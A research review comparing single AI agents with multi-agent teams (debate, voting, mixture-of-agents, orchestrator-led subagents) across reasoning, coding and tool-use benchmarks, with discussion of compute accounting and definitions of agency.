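The table gives average accuracy over the four models and both question sets.

| Cap on thinking tokens | Single agent | Parallel subtasks | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 32.2% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 34.2% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 36.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.3% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 39.6% | 42.0% |
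| 10,000 | 42.6% | 39.9% | 42.0% |

At budgets of 500 tokens and above, the single agent has the highest average, though debate comes within a point of it at the largest budgets. Tran and Kiela discount the results at 100 tokens because neither kind of system can write useful reasoning in so few tokens. The cap also seems not to have limited every team, since the sequential team with Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.4% on FRAMES with a cap of 100 tokens and 69.1% with a cap of 10,000.

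Parallel subtasks never caught up with the single agent, probably in large part because of the questions chosen. If each fact depends on the one before, as in the earlier question about the boss of George's friend, a planner cannot write truly independent subtasks. The gap was widest for the DeepSeek model on MuSiQue, where parallel subtasks scored 31.9% and the single agent 41.7% at the largest budget.

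Equal caps also did not lead to equal token use. With a cap of 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 260 thinking tokens per question as a single agent and about 530 as a sequential team, though Gemini's counts of thinking tokens are only approximate. The team was less accurate, at 28.7% against 33.1%, despite apparently using more tokens.

The two systems also failed on different questions. Of the 1,175 questions, both were right on 265, only the single agent on 124, and only the team on 72. The team's reasoning covered about twice as many people, places and things as the single agent's. Sometimes this helped the team find an answer the single agent had missed, but more often the team drifted away from the question.

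A single agent does not always do best with a stronger model. On MuSiQue with 5,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.0% using debate and 41.9% as a single agent. When Tran and Kiela told the single agent to list possible readings of the question before answering, its score rose to 45.5%, closing much of the gap.

Tran and Kiela tested the limits of their data processing argument by damaging the text in four ways, using Qwen3 and a 1,000-token cap. The single agent scored higher when 30% of tokens were masked or replaced by random ones, but the sequential team scored higher at 70%. Deleting tokens produced no such reversal, and the single agent stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences. A team therefore seems to help most when misleading or corrupted text derails one line of reasoning, which is a narrower condition than having a long context.

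### An audit of nine studies

In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine studies, including the four above, to see which baselines they had compared teams of agents with. For 318 comparisons, the studies report both a single greedy pass and a sampled baseline such as a vote. Teams beat the single pass in 123 of these, but in 53 of those 123 they did not beat the sampled baseline. Only 15 of those 53 wins over the single pass were clearly larger than chance variation, so many of the 53 were probably noise.

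Across 474 comparisons with a sampled or resource-matched baseline, teams scored 4.2 points lower on average and did not beat the baseline in 74% of cases. The average difference was negative in all eight studies that used such baselines, and was +2.0 points in the ninth study, by Wunderlich and colleagues.

The 4.2-point gap is a poor guide to how often teams help in general. Six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical audits, and one contributes 180 of the 516 team configurations. The gap also depends on the kind of baseline, at 5.1 points against sampled baselines but only 1.2 against those with a matched resource. Conversely, authors who introduce a new team design may choose baselines that flatter it. One method was 8.9 points ahead in the paper that introduced it and 2.4 points behind in a later audit.

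### When agents share the evidence, and when they don't

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi then ran an experiment that counted all tokens. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, for three rounds. They scored 56.7% using about 19,600 tokens per question, while a vote over 16 independent answers scored 58.1% using about 14,000. Given the uncertainty, debate could be anywhere from 6.5 points worse than voting to 3.5 points better at equal tokens.

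A placebo test suggests that the content of the messages hardly affected accuracy. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi replaced each message with text about a different question, the debate still scored 55.0%. Real messages did make agents agree more, including on wrong answers. Debates ended with a unanimous wrong answer on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

All the agents in that test had the same information. In a second task, five agents had to choose among four candidates, and each saw only part of the evidence. All of them saw four criteria that favoured the wrong candidate. Six further criteria together favoured the right one, but each agent saw only two of those. An agent that relies only on the evidence it saw will usually choose wrongly, so a vote will usually pick the wrong candidate too.

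Debate helped here, but not enough to be useful. It scored 18.2%, while a vote over 30 answers that used almost the same number of tokens scored 1.0%. Random guessing would score 25%, and the placebo debate scored 24.8%. A single greedy pass that saw all the evidence scored 92.5% with 777 tokens, about a thirtieth of what the debate used.

In the debate logs, every agent mentioned all of its private criteria in only 6% of cases. Most agents began by favoring the wrong candidate, and an agent whose four peers agreed with it changed its mind only 4.4% of the time. Giving workers separate evidence therefore helps a team only if they report it and someone combines it properly. An orchestrator can instruct its workers to report all their evidence, but these debaters had no such instruction. When the evidence fits into one context, giving all of it to one agent takes far less compute.

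### Teams that software designs

Jwalapuram and colleagues tested six systems that automatically design a team, either for each question or in advance. They used GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model GPT-OSS 120B on science and mathematics questions. They also included two tests that go beyond pure reasoning, fixing software bugs and searching a collection of documents. The vote usually matched or beat the designed teams, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The exception was HLE-Maths, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained significantly from working in teams.

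Many of the designs turned out to be votes in effect. AFlow searches for good workflows by trying them on practice questions, and half of the 14 it settled on ran a single prompt three times and combined the answers. In another system, DyLAN, agents running on GPT-5 all agreed from the start in over 90% of cases, so they had nothing to discuss.

To find out whether the tasks were to blame, Jwalapuram and colleagues built a task that is easy to divide. Each problem lists 30 days of share prices and the trades of several investors, and asks which investor could first (or last) have reached a given profit or loss. They designed a team for it by hand. One model call turns the problem into a structured plan. A Python program then processes the investors in parallel, and for each investor one worker finds the prices and another does the calculation. The program itself compares the results and picks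 the investor.

With GPT-5, this team scored 96.5%, while the five-sample vote scored 57.0% at similar cost. This is the clearest success for divided work in any of these studies. GPT-OSS improved from 26.1% to 36.1%, while GPT-4o made too many errors in the individual steps to benefit. The best of the automatic systems raised GPT-5's score by only 6 points, at 1.9 times the cost of the vote.

The team of agents doesn't account for all of the large gain, though, because ordinary code handled the coordination and the final comparison. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists this result as a comparison with unequal tools. The result also doesn't show that several agents are necessary, since one instance could run the same steps in sequence.

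### The result in favour of teams

Wunderlich and colleagues tested 34 configurations on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions with Llama 3.1 70B, and repeated parts of the study with the 8B model and a second benchmark. They plotted accuracy against estimated running time instead of fixing one budget, and looked for the Pareto front, the configurations that no faster one could match in accuracy.

Mixture-of-agents came out best. In this design, several copies of the model answer the question independently. In the next layer, each copy reads all the answers and writes an improved one, and after one or more such layers a final call merges the results. With up to about 20 times the compute of a single chain of thought, the best scores were:

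| Method | Best setting | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | one answer | 64.3% |
| Majority vote | 10 answers | 68.7% |
| Debate | 4 agents, 2 rounds | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 copies, 4 layers | 71.4% |

Voting stopped improving at about ten answers, while mixture-of-agents kept improving up to the largest size tested. Mixture-of-agents worked best with one more copy than layers. Wunderlich and colleagues still recommend voting when the compute available is less than about three times that of one chain of thought.

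They also mixed model sizes, which is relevant to the common practice of pairing a strong orchestrator with cheaper workers. Using the 8B model only for the final merge lowered the score by 1.8 points. Using it for the workers and keeping the 70B model for the merge lowered the score by 18.5 points. The strong model could not make up for weak workers in this design, and the team scored well below a single 70B answer.

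### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement may come from how the studies count compute. By the formulas Wunderlich and colleagues use, the 70B model takes about 12 times as long to write a token as to read one. Teams read a lot, and about two thirds of the tokens in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's MMLU-Pro debate were read rather than written. A count of total tokens gives both kinds the same weight. Debate trailed the vote by only about 1.5 points there, so counting time instead might close the gap.

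It can't explain why mixture-of-agents scored only 50.8% in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test, with 11 calls per question. A vote over the five first answers from the debate would have scored about 55.9% with fewer than half as many calls. Model size is not an obvious explanation either, because Wunderlich and colleagues found efficient mixture-of-agents settings with the 8B model too.

Tuning is a more likely cause. Wunderlich and colleagues tried many combinations of copies and layers, while Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested one two-layer setting. Tuning can reveal how good a method really is, but it can also select a setting that scored well by chance. In a simulation by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 20 team designs were all as good as the baseline, yet the one that did best on 100 practice questions appeared about 7 points better than it really was. The bias would be smaller with 1,000 questions, but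 the disputed effect is only 2.7 points. A vote has only one setting to tune, the number of answers, so chance inflates its score less. Each of Wunderlich and colleagues' scores is also uncertain by about 3 points either way. They rely on the pattern recurring across settings, which makes it more credible but does not establish the size of the gain.

The models also matter. Wunderlich and colleagues tested no reasoning models, which can use a large budget by thinking for longer in one thread. Without that option, the main alternative to a team is voting, whose gains level off early. When Tran and Kiela gave the single agent a long thread, the advantage of teams mostly disappeared. But more sequential work is not enough by itself. Llama did worse when it repeatedly revised its own answer than when it used a single chain of thought.

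Finally, on very hard problems the right answer may appear only once among several wrong ones. A vote then fails, but a capable model that reads all the answers may recognise the right one. This could be why Jwalapuram and colleagues found their exception in hard mathematics and only with strong models.

Nearly all these questions have one right answer, which suits voting. For tasks that call for many different ideas, *Single-Agent Generation Surpasses Multi-Agent Systems in Semantic Diversity* (2026) reports that a single agent produced more varied ideas than parallel agents given the same prompts. This was because the single agent could see what it had already written, while the parallel agents often repeated one another.

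### Accuracy is not agency

All these experiments measure accuracy, so they support the compute view's explanation of why teams score well but don't test its claim that fan-out adds no agency. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-agent Mark* that much of the field's research borrows the vocabulary of multi-agent systems while neglecting their principles, including the social side of agency.

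Most of the teams also differ from the subagents in a coding assistant. Researchers usually fixed the number of workers and the pattern of messages beforehand, whereas an orchestrator in Codex or Claude Code can start another worker after reading the first reports. Except in the bug-fixing and document-search tests, the workers had nothing to look up and no files to change. Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be better at dividing work and merging results.

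## On long tasks with tools, what do parallel subagents add?

On long tasks with tools, parallel subagents usually add a few points to the score, at about two to five times the cost of a single agent, but the effect varies widely between tasks. In one broad comparison, an orchestrator with workers scored 80% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, but only half as high on planning tasks in a game.

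### Six kinds of task

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares five ways of arranging agents on six sets of tasks, all of which require an agent to act, observe the result and adjust. The latest version covers 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.

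One arrangement is a single agent. The centralised arrangement has an orchestrator with workers and is the closest to ordinary fan-out. In the independent arrangement, workers never communicate, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. In the decentralised arrangement, agents debate each other. The hybrid arrangement adds some of that debate to the centralised one. The table gives average scores for the single agent and the centralised team.

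| Task set | Single agent | Orchestrator with workers | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

Independent workers on the Minecraft tasks had the worst result, scoring 17.0%, a relative loss of 70.0%. The average change across all teams and task sets was −0.3%.

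Relative percentages make a gain from a low starting point look large. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends a measure that does not depend on the starting point, such as the odds ratio. By the odds ratio, the largest loss was bigger than the largest gain. The orchestrator multiplied the odds of success by 3.2 in financial analysis, while independent workers divided them by 6.4 in Minecraft.

The agents' logs suggest why the two task sets differ so much. In financial analysis, one worker could read news about a merger while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. A single agent had to do these jobs one after another and covered less. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the stones and crafting. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all the agents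 could already see, and it spent much of its budget on messages.

### What the headline figures measure

Kim and colleagues report that independent workers amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with an orchestrator. In the Google blog post *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, Kim and Liu (2026) describe this amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. Kim and colleagues' paper instead defines it as an estimate of the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the agents' logs.

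By the average scores, independent workers failed about 1.2 times as often as single agents, and teams with an orchestrator failed about as often as single agents. The 17.2 figure can't mean that independent workers fail 17 times as often, because single agents already failed on 53% of the tasks. It is also hard to interpret because the paper records no coordination failures for independent workers, which never coordinate. The average scores are better evidence that checking helps, since teams with an orchestrator succeeded on 46.3% of tasks and independent workers on 37.0%.

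Another prominent claim is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. This threshold comes from a regression equation fitted to all 260 results, in which the effect of adding agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236 × P, where P is the single agent's score in standard deviations above the average. The effect falls to zero when P is about 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of about 45%.

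The threshold is imprecise. The 95% interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the second coefficient were exactly right, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The second coefficient, which expresses the ceiling, is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for similarities among results from the same task set, although Kim and colleagues call the ceiling their most robust finding. The coefficient that remains significant shows only that systems score higher where single agents also score higher.

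On the software and command-line tasks, the rule correctly predicted whether the best team would gain or lose in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set. But each combination used only 20 tasks, so its score is uncertain by about 20 points either way. A low starting score also doesn't guarantee a gain, since adding an orchestrator made results worse on command-line work even though single agents averaged well below 45%.

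Comparing a team's gain with the single agent's score can also mislead, because a single agent that gets lucky on a small sample scores high, which makes the team's gain look small. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, avoided this by measuring each model's ability on other tasks. They tested the rule in simulated customer service, with a team of an orchestrator, a database agent and a policy adviser.

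Yang and Shi limited the team's output tokens based on what the single agent used. The team did worse in 12 of 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. In the two cases where the rule predicted a gain, the team lost by 13 and 22 points. However, the orchestrator planned without seeing descriptions of the database agent's tools, so a better-built team might lose by much less. Yang and Shi also could not determine whether stronger models gain less from teamwork.

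Kim and colleagues' full equation predicts scores only moderately well. It explains 37% of the variance in held-out results (a cross-validated R² of 0.373), compared with 36% for an equation that includes only model ability, the number of tools and the number of agents. Kim and Liu reported an R² of 0.513 for an earlier version with 180 configurations and four task sets. The full equation picks the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations, but these come from the same six task sets used to fit it, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it predicts scores poorly on an unfamiliar task set.

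### Counting tool calls as well as tokens

Kim and colleagues gave every system the same tools and the same budget of about 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, but other kinds of effort were unequal. Teams with an orchestrator averaged 27.7 turns and single agents 7.2, so a team had about 170 reasoning tokens per turn, compared with 670 for a single agent. Single agents also achieved about three times as many successes per thousand tokens, although the two success rates were almost identical. This token count must therefore include tokens outside the matched budget.

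Two systems that use the same number of reasoning tokens can still use different resources, partly because of tool calls. A call can bring in new evidence, so a comparison that matches only reasoning tokens may favour the system that makes more calls. In Anthropic's 2025 analysis, tokens, tool calls and the choice of model together explained performance better than tokens alone. A call can also take money or time that token counts don't measure, such as a search fee or ten minutes of running tests.

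Tool calls also increase the number of tokens an agent reads, because the model has to process its context again after each one. Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and makes 100 calls, each adding 1,000 tokens to its context. It reads about 7 million tokens in total. If five workers with the same instructions make 20 calls each, they read only about 3 million tokens between them, because their contexts stay shorter. Dividing a fixed number of calls among workers can therefore reduce the number of tokens read, but this saving is lost if the workers repeat each other's searches or make many more calls.

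Reading can account for much of an agent's cost. In Yang and Shi's pilot, the single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed and stored. For GPT-5.6 Sol, reading a stored token costs a fiftieth as much as writing a new one, so reading 57 stored tokens costs slightly more than writing one. A fair comparison should either count tokens read, tokens written and tool calls separately, or convert them into money and also report running time.

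Kim and colleagues' finding that teams struggle on tasks with many tools concerns a different quantity, the number of tools available. Each of their six task sets has its own number of tools, so it is hard to separate the effect of tools from other differences between the tasks. The losses also do not consistently grow with the number of tools. The orchestrator's team lost only 1.2% on the office tasks, which offer 16 tools, but 19.2% on the command-line tasks, which offer two.

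### Building whole programs

Lyu and colleagues tested Codex's built-in subagents on tasks that take from minutes to many hours. The agents had to write whole programs, which contain enough code to divide but also many interdependent parts. The agents could not see the tests that determined their score, so they had to judge for themselves when they were done.

The tasks were drawn at random from two benchmarks, 30 from each. NL2Repo gives the agent a written specification for a Python library. In ProgramBench, the agent gets a program's documentation and a copy it can run, but not the source code, and must write a new program that behaves the same way.

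In one setup, the agent worked alone. In the other, an extra sentence allowed it to delegate independent parts when useful and decide how to divide the work. Both agents worked until they declared the task complete or reached the four-hour limit. The table shows the share of hidden tests that the finished programs passed. Costs are calculated using GPT-5.6 Sol's prices for every model.

| Model and benchmark | Score, alone → with subagents | Cost per task |
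|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, NL2Repo | 67.7% → 70.6% | $3.02 → $11.56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ProgramBench | 76.2% → 77.4% | $5.69 → $18.32 |
| GPT-6 Sol, ProgramBench | 69.5% → 71.0% | $1.77 → $5.52 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, ProgramBench | 79.5% → 84.2% | $5.50 → $14.30 |

Subagents added about 1 to 5 points at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. More than half of the largest gain came from one task, on which GPT-6.1 Sol scored 13.0% alone and 87.7% with subagents. With GPT-5.6 Sol, two runs of the same setup on the same ProgramBench task differed by about 7 points on average, more than the average gain. The gain is credible mainly because it appeared in all three generations of the model.

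At equal cost, the single agent matched or beat the team on both benchmarks. After spending $3 on ProgramBench, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol working alone passed 67.6% of the tests, while the team's unfinished programs passed none.

When GPT-5.6 Sol delegated to the smaller, cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna, the team scored more than 2 points below the single agent on both benchmarks and still cost more. Kim and colleagues likewise found that, on web research tasks, strong workers mattered more than a strong orchestrator.

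Subagents saved time only where each part they built was useful on its own. NL2Repo tests each module separately, and after five minutes the team of subagents had passed 47.2% of the tests, while the single agent had passed 16.9%. ProgramBench runs the whole program, so no test can pass until an agent writes the file that connects the modules. The team typically wrote that file after 11.6 minutes and the single agent after 9.0 minutes.

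### One sentence in place of a team

A team differs from a single agent in several ways at once, so comparing their scores cannot show which difference matters. The workers may run more checks, they start with empty contexts, and they usually divide the code into more files. Lyu and colleagues ran the most direct test yet of whether delegation supplies something a single agent lacks. They gave a single agent the first two of these advantages, one at a time and without subagents. If the single agent then catches up, delegation is only one way to get that advantage, but if a gap remains, delegation may contribute something else.

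Single agents often stopped too early. Lyu and colleagues read 17 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol on seven hard tasks, and in every run the agent stopped right after one of its own checks passed. One agent rebuilding a database tool stopped without ever connecting its program to a database.

The researchers therefore added one instruction for the single agent. Before writing any code, it had to run the reference program with all its commands and options and record what happened. After writing its program, it had to check it against every recorded behaviour. The researchers tested this on 16 hard ProgramBench tasks.

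| Model | Score alone | Gain from subagents | Gain from the instruction | Extra cost of subagents | Extra cost of the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | +8.8 | +6.7 | +275% | +50% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5% | +6.0 | +0.8 | +291% | +5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5% | +2.8 | −1.5 | +176% | −9% |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction produced about three quarters of the average gain from subagents at much lower cost. It had little effect on the newer models. Lyu and colleagues think GPT-6.1 Sol may already check its work about as much as these tasks require, since it worked for an average of 67 minutes before stopping, compared with 32 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

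The pattern is clearest on atlas, a task in which the agent builds a copy of a tool for managing database schemas. GPT-5.6 Sol stopped at 47% working alone. It reached 77% with subagents, and 75% with the instruction but no subagents. GPT-6.1 Sol reached 88% alone, and subagents added only 2 points, so the newer model alone did better than the older one with subagents. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, working alone in Claude Code, stopped after an hour at 81.7%. It reached 91.1% when the researchers kept it working for four hours, and 91.5% when they told it to probe first.

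However, atlas is an extreme case. On the median task, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 1.3 points from the instruction and 4.9 from subagents, so the instruction usually recovered much less than the averages suggest. The instruction also requires a reference program, which most software projects lack. On four hard NL2Repo tasks, the researchers instead told the agent to check every example in the specification, and its scores fell on all four.

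The gains also don't closely follow the number of checks, which may matter less than what the agents checked. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the team compared its program with the reference a median of 17 times, versus 15.3 for the single agent, and scored 8.8 points higher on average. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the team made 56 comparisons, versus 19 for the single agent, but scored only 2.8 points higher.

It is also unclear whether newer models need subagents less. The average gain on the 16 hard tasks fell with each generation, as the table shows. But on the ten of those tasks from the random sample, the median gain rose from 2.0 to 5.6 to 8.4 points. Lyu and colleagues also cite a study in which Keenan Samway and colleagues ran their own team of agents on all 200 ProgramBench tasks and found the largest gains on easy ones.

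### Starting again with an empty context

The next ingredient was a fresh context. Lyu and colleagues had single agents work on three hard tasks for 8 to 12 hours, by which time their scores were rising only slowly. The researchers then continued the runs from the same code in two ways. In some runs the agent resumed its old conversation, while in others the researchers cleared its context every three hours, so each new session started with only the files.

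The fresh sessions made faster progress during the first hour in all six comparisons, which covered three tasks and two models. The final scores were close in five of the six. The exception was GPT-6.1 Sol on delta, a program for viewing the differences between files. The resumed session spent its first hour on syntax highlighting, the one open item in its notes, and six hours later it still passed the same tests. The fresh sessions checked many parts of the program and passed 10 to 20 more tests within half an hour.

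A new team that started from the same code improved it sooner than the fresh single sessions, but at a higher cost. For the same money, the team did about as well as the fresh sessions when both used GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 1.5 points worse when both used GPT-6.1 Sol. At this stage, starting a single agent with an empty context helped about as much as using subagents.

One gap remained on delta with GPT-5.6 Sol, where a team that started from scratch did clearly better for the same money than any single agent, resumed or fresh. The single agent had put all 7,728 lines of its code in one file, while the team had split its code among 22. Lyu and colleagues suspect that the split helped, but telling a single agent to split its code the same way produced at most a quarter of the team's lead after four hours. This is the study's best evidence that delegation adds something beyond extra compute,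 although the equal-cost comparison used only one run per setup.

Dividing the code also created new ways to fail. On solar, a compiler, the orchestrator added a check that wrongly rejected any string followed by a line break, including the one in every import line. It then ran 27 tests, but they all used one-line programs and missed the mistake. The team finished 20.4 points below the single agent, partly because of this mistake and partly because many features had never worked. In an extra test with a Lua interpreter, subagents wrote the libraries, but no agent provided a mechanism that two of them needed in the core program, so the team failed 69 tests.

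### What agents do when they may delegate

When allowed to delegate, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in every run on the random tasks, usually starting about seven to ten workers. It delegated even on easy tasks, although the instruction was to delegate only when useful.

Opus 5.5 was more selective on ten ProgramBench tasks. It started 4 to 13 workers on four of them and at most two on each of the others. On three of those four, the team scored 12.6 to 18.6 points higher than the single agent, and on the fourth both scored above 99%. On the other six, the two setups finished within 2 points of each other. But Opus 5.5 also delegated in every run on ten NL2Repo tasks, where the team averaged 90.5% and the single agent 94.4%, a gap due mostly to one failed task. Grok 4.6 and MiniMax-M3 were also allowed to delegate but never did on delta or solar. Models therefore differ in how often they delegate, and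 frequent delegation is not good evidence that a task requires it.

### A team or more effort

A developer with a larger budget can add subagents or let a single agent think for longer. *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), by the model-testing company Vals AI, compares the two options on 50 web applications. Vals AI ran GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 at medium and maximum reasoning effort, each alone and as a team. The lead agent could have up to five subagents at once, and Vals AI instructed it to divide and delegate the work, then combine and check the results. Other agents then clicked through each finished application to see what worked.

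| Model and effort | Score, alone → team | Cost per application | Median time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 77.6% → 84.9% | $1.22 → $3.07 | 12.4 → 11.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% → 90.4% | $4.82 → $8.54 | 38.4 → 27.6 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% → 91.2% | $4.08 → $9.10 | 20.3 → 26.6 |
| Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% → 93.2% | $23.77 → $122 | 74.7 → 174.1 |

Only the 7.3-point gain for GPT-6 Sol at medium effort was statistically significant. The 3.4-point gain for Opus 5.5 at maximum effort could be chance, and it cost almost $100 more per application. Vals AI ran each setup once, so the study does not measure how much an application's score varies between runs of the same setup.

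For GPT-6 Sol, adding a team and raising the reasoning effort gave similar value for money. Compared with a single agent at medium effort, the medium-effort team gained about 3.9 points per extra dollar, and a single agent at maximum effort gained about 3.2. A single agent at an effort level between medium and maximum might have matched the team at the same price, but Vals AI did not test one. The clearest difference was time. The team finished in 12 minutes and the maximum-effort single agent in 38. These results fit the compute view well, because the extra workers acted much like extra reasoning run in parallel.

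Choosing a better model helped more than either option. Opus 5.5 working alone at medium effort scored 91.5% for $4.08, while the maximum-effort GPT-6 Sol team scored 90.4% for $8.54.

GPT-6 Sol divided the application among parallel subagents within the first few minutes and tested the result itself. Opus 5.5 usually began by writing down how the parts would fit together, then used successive waves of builders and testers. The waves lengthened the critical path, and its teams took longer than the single agent. Most of the extra cost came from rereading stored context. At maximum effort, the Opus 5.5 subagents read a median of 224 million stored tokens per application, about four times as many as the single agent.

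### Do larger swarms make AI more intelligent or only faster?

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam argues that large numbers of parallel agents mainly add speed. They can get through many problems sooner, but their ability to solve harder ones grows very slowly with their number and may stop growing. He disputes forecasts that millions of AI researchers working in parallel will cause rapid self-improvement. According to Naam, OpenAI's token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold.

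Several results above support the claim about harder problems. The teams in Codex and at Vals AI gained little for their cost, and Kim and colleagues saw diminishing returns with far fewer agents than Naam discusses. They tested Gemini 2.0 Flash in teams of up to nine agents, and results peaked at seven. Turns also grew faster than the number of agents. By their formula, a team of ten would need about 157 turns, compared with 7.2 for a single agent, so a fixed budget would leave little reasoning for each turn.

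The claim that teams finish faster holds less reliably. GPT-6 Sol's teams saved time in Vals AI's tests, but Opus 5.5's teams took up to 2.3 times as long as the single agent. On ProgramBench, the GPT-5.6 Sol team and the single agent both took about 40 minutes.

Diminishing returns may also depend on how agents share what they find. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) reports gains that continue up to 128 agents. Its agents have no orchestrator or assigned jobs. They publish messages to a shared store and cite the ones they find useful, which helps other agents pick out good evidence. The paper attributes the poor scaling of earlier systems to agents having to read a growing number of messages.

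The benefit of adding agents also depends on how hard the problem is. Suppose each agent independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem, and a perfect checker recognises any correct answer. The chance that at least one agent succeeds is 1% with 100 agents, 9.5% with 1,000 and 63% with 10,000. A test with ten or a hundred agents would show almost no benefit, even though 10,000 agents would probably succeed. Mathematics is closer to this case than most software is, because a computer can check a formal proof completely.

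OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run is therefore a difficult case for Naam, but it doesn't settle the question. Its roughly 10,000 agents wrote in days what would have taken a single instance a century, a difference large enough to decide whether anyone gets an answer at all. OpenAI published no comparison with a smaller group that had the same token budget and more time, so the run does not show whether the number of agents contributed anything besides speed. Naam acknowledges having less experimental data than the argument needs and expects to revise the argument as more arrives.

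## What makes a system more agentic?

In most accounts, a system is more agentic if it works out more of the steps to a goal itself, affects the world more directly, and would act differently if its actions had different effects. None of the main definitions measures agency by the number of subagents, so under them, adding subagents mostly multiplies whatever agency a single one already has.

### Lists of features

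Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, treat agency as a matter of degree. They name four characteristics that increase it, especially in combination:

- Underspecification is the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal that operators or designers provide without a concrete specification of how to do it.
- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world without mediation or intervention by a human.
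- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if its designers had built or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which its design or training leads it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions over a long horizon.

Their example is a literature review. Someone using a search engine has to type the queries, read the papers and write up the findings. A system that needs only the topic and does the rest is more agentic, whether one instance reads all the papers or ten instances split them.

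Delegation can increase or reduce underspecification. If the user no longer has to divide the work, the system as a whole has more to decide, but each worker has less to decide than the orchestrator did because it receives a narrower objective with its own boundaries.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control. Efficacy is the ability to perceive and causally affect an environment, and is higher where the effects matter more. Goal complexity rises as a system handles longer plans and more subgoals. Generality is the ability to work across different roles, contexts and tasks. The paper rates four systems as follows:

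| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a Go program | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo searches a huge number of move sequences during a game, yet it has the lowest rating on three of the four dimensions, so heavy use of inference-time compute doesn't guarantee a high rating. The step from ChatGPT-3.5 to Claude is harder to interpret because both the model and the tools changed. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that one model's profile can vary greatly with the tools and environment a developer gives it.

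The number of workers is not one of their dimensions, but it could affect a rating indirectly. They suggest that the measure of efficacy could be refined to include speed and scale, which would favour a large fan-out. They also treat direction by another AI system as external control, so a worker under an orchestrator is less autonomous than the same model working without one. Goal complexity reaches level 3 when a system breaks a goal into subgoals. An orchestrator does this when it writes assignments, but a single agent can also do it in a chain of thought.

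Some researchers use "agentic" in a way that favours the agency view. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reviews 21 scholarly works and includes the ability to communicate and coordinate with other agents among the attributes of agentic AI. This is evidence about how people use the term, but it doesn't show that coordination adds any of the other attributes. A few models without tools would have this attribute if they exchanged messages.

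### A causal test for agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes an experiment for telling whether a system is an agent. The test is whether the system would adapt its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, if those actions influenced the world differently. A firm passes because it would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to fit a pipe and block it fails because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

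In their worked example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability pq + (1−p)(1−q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 if it chooses left.

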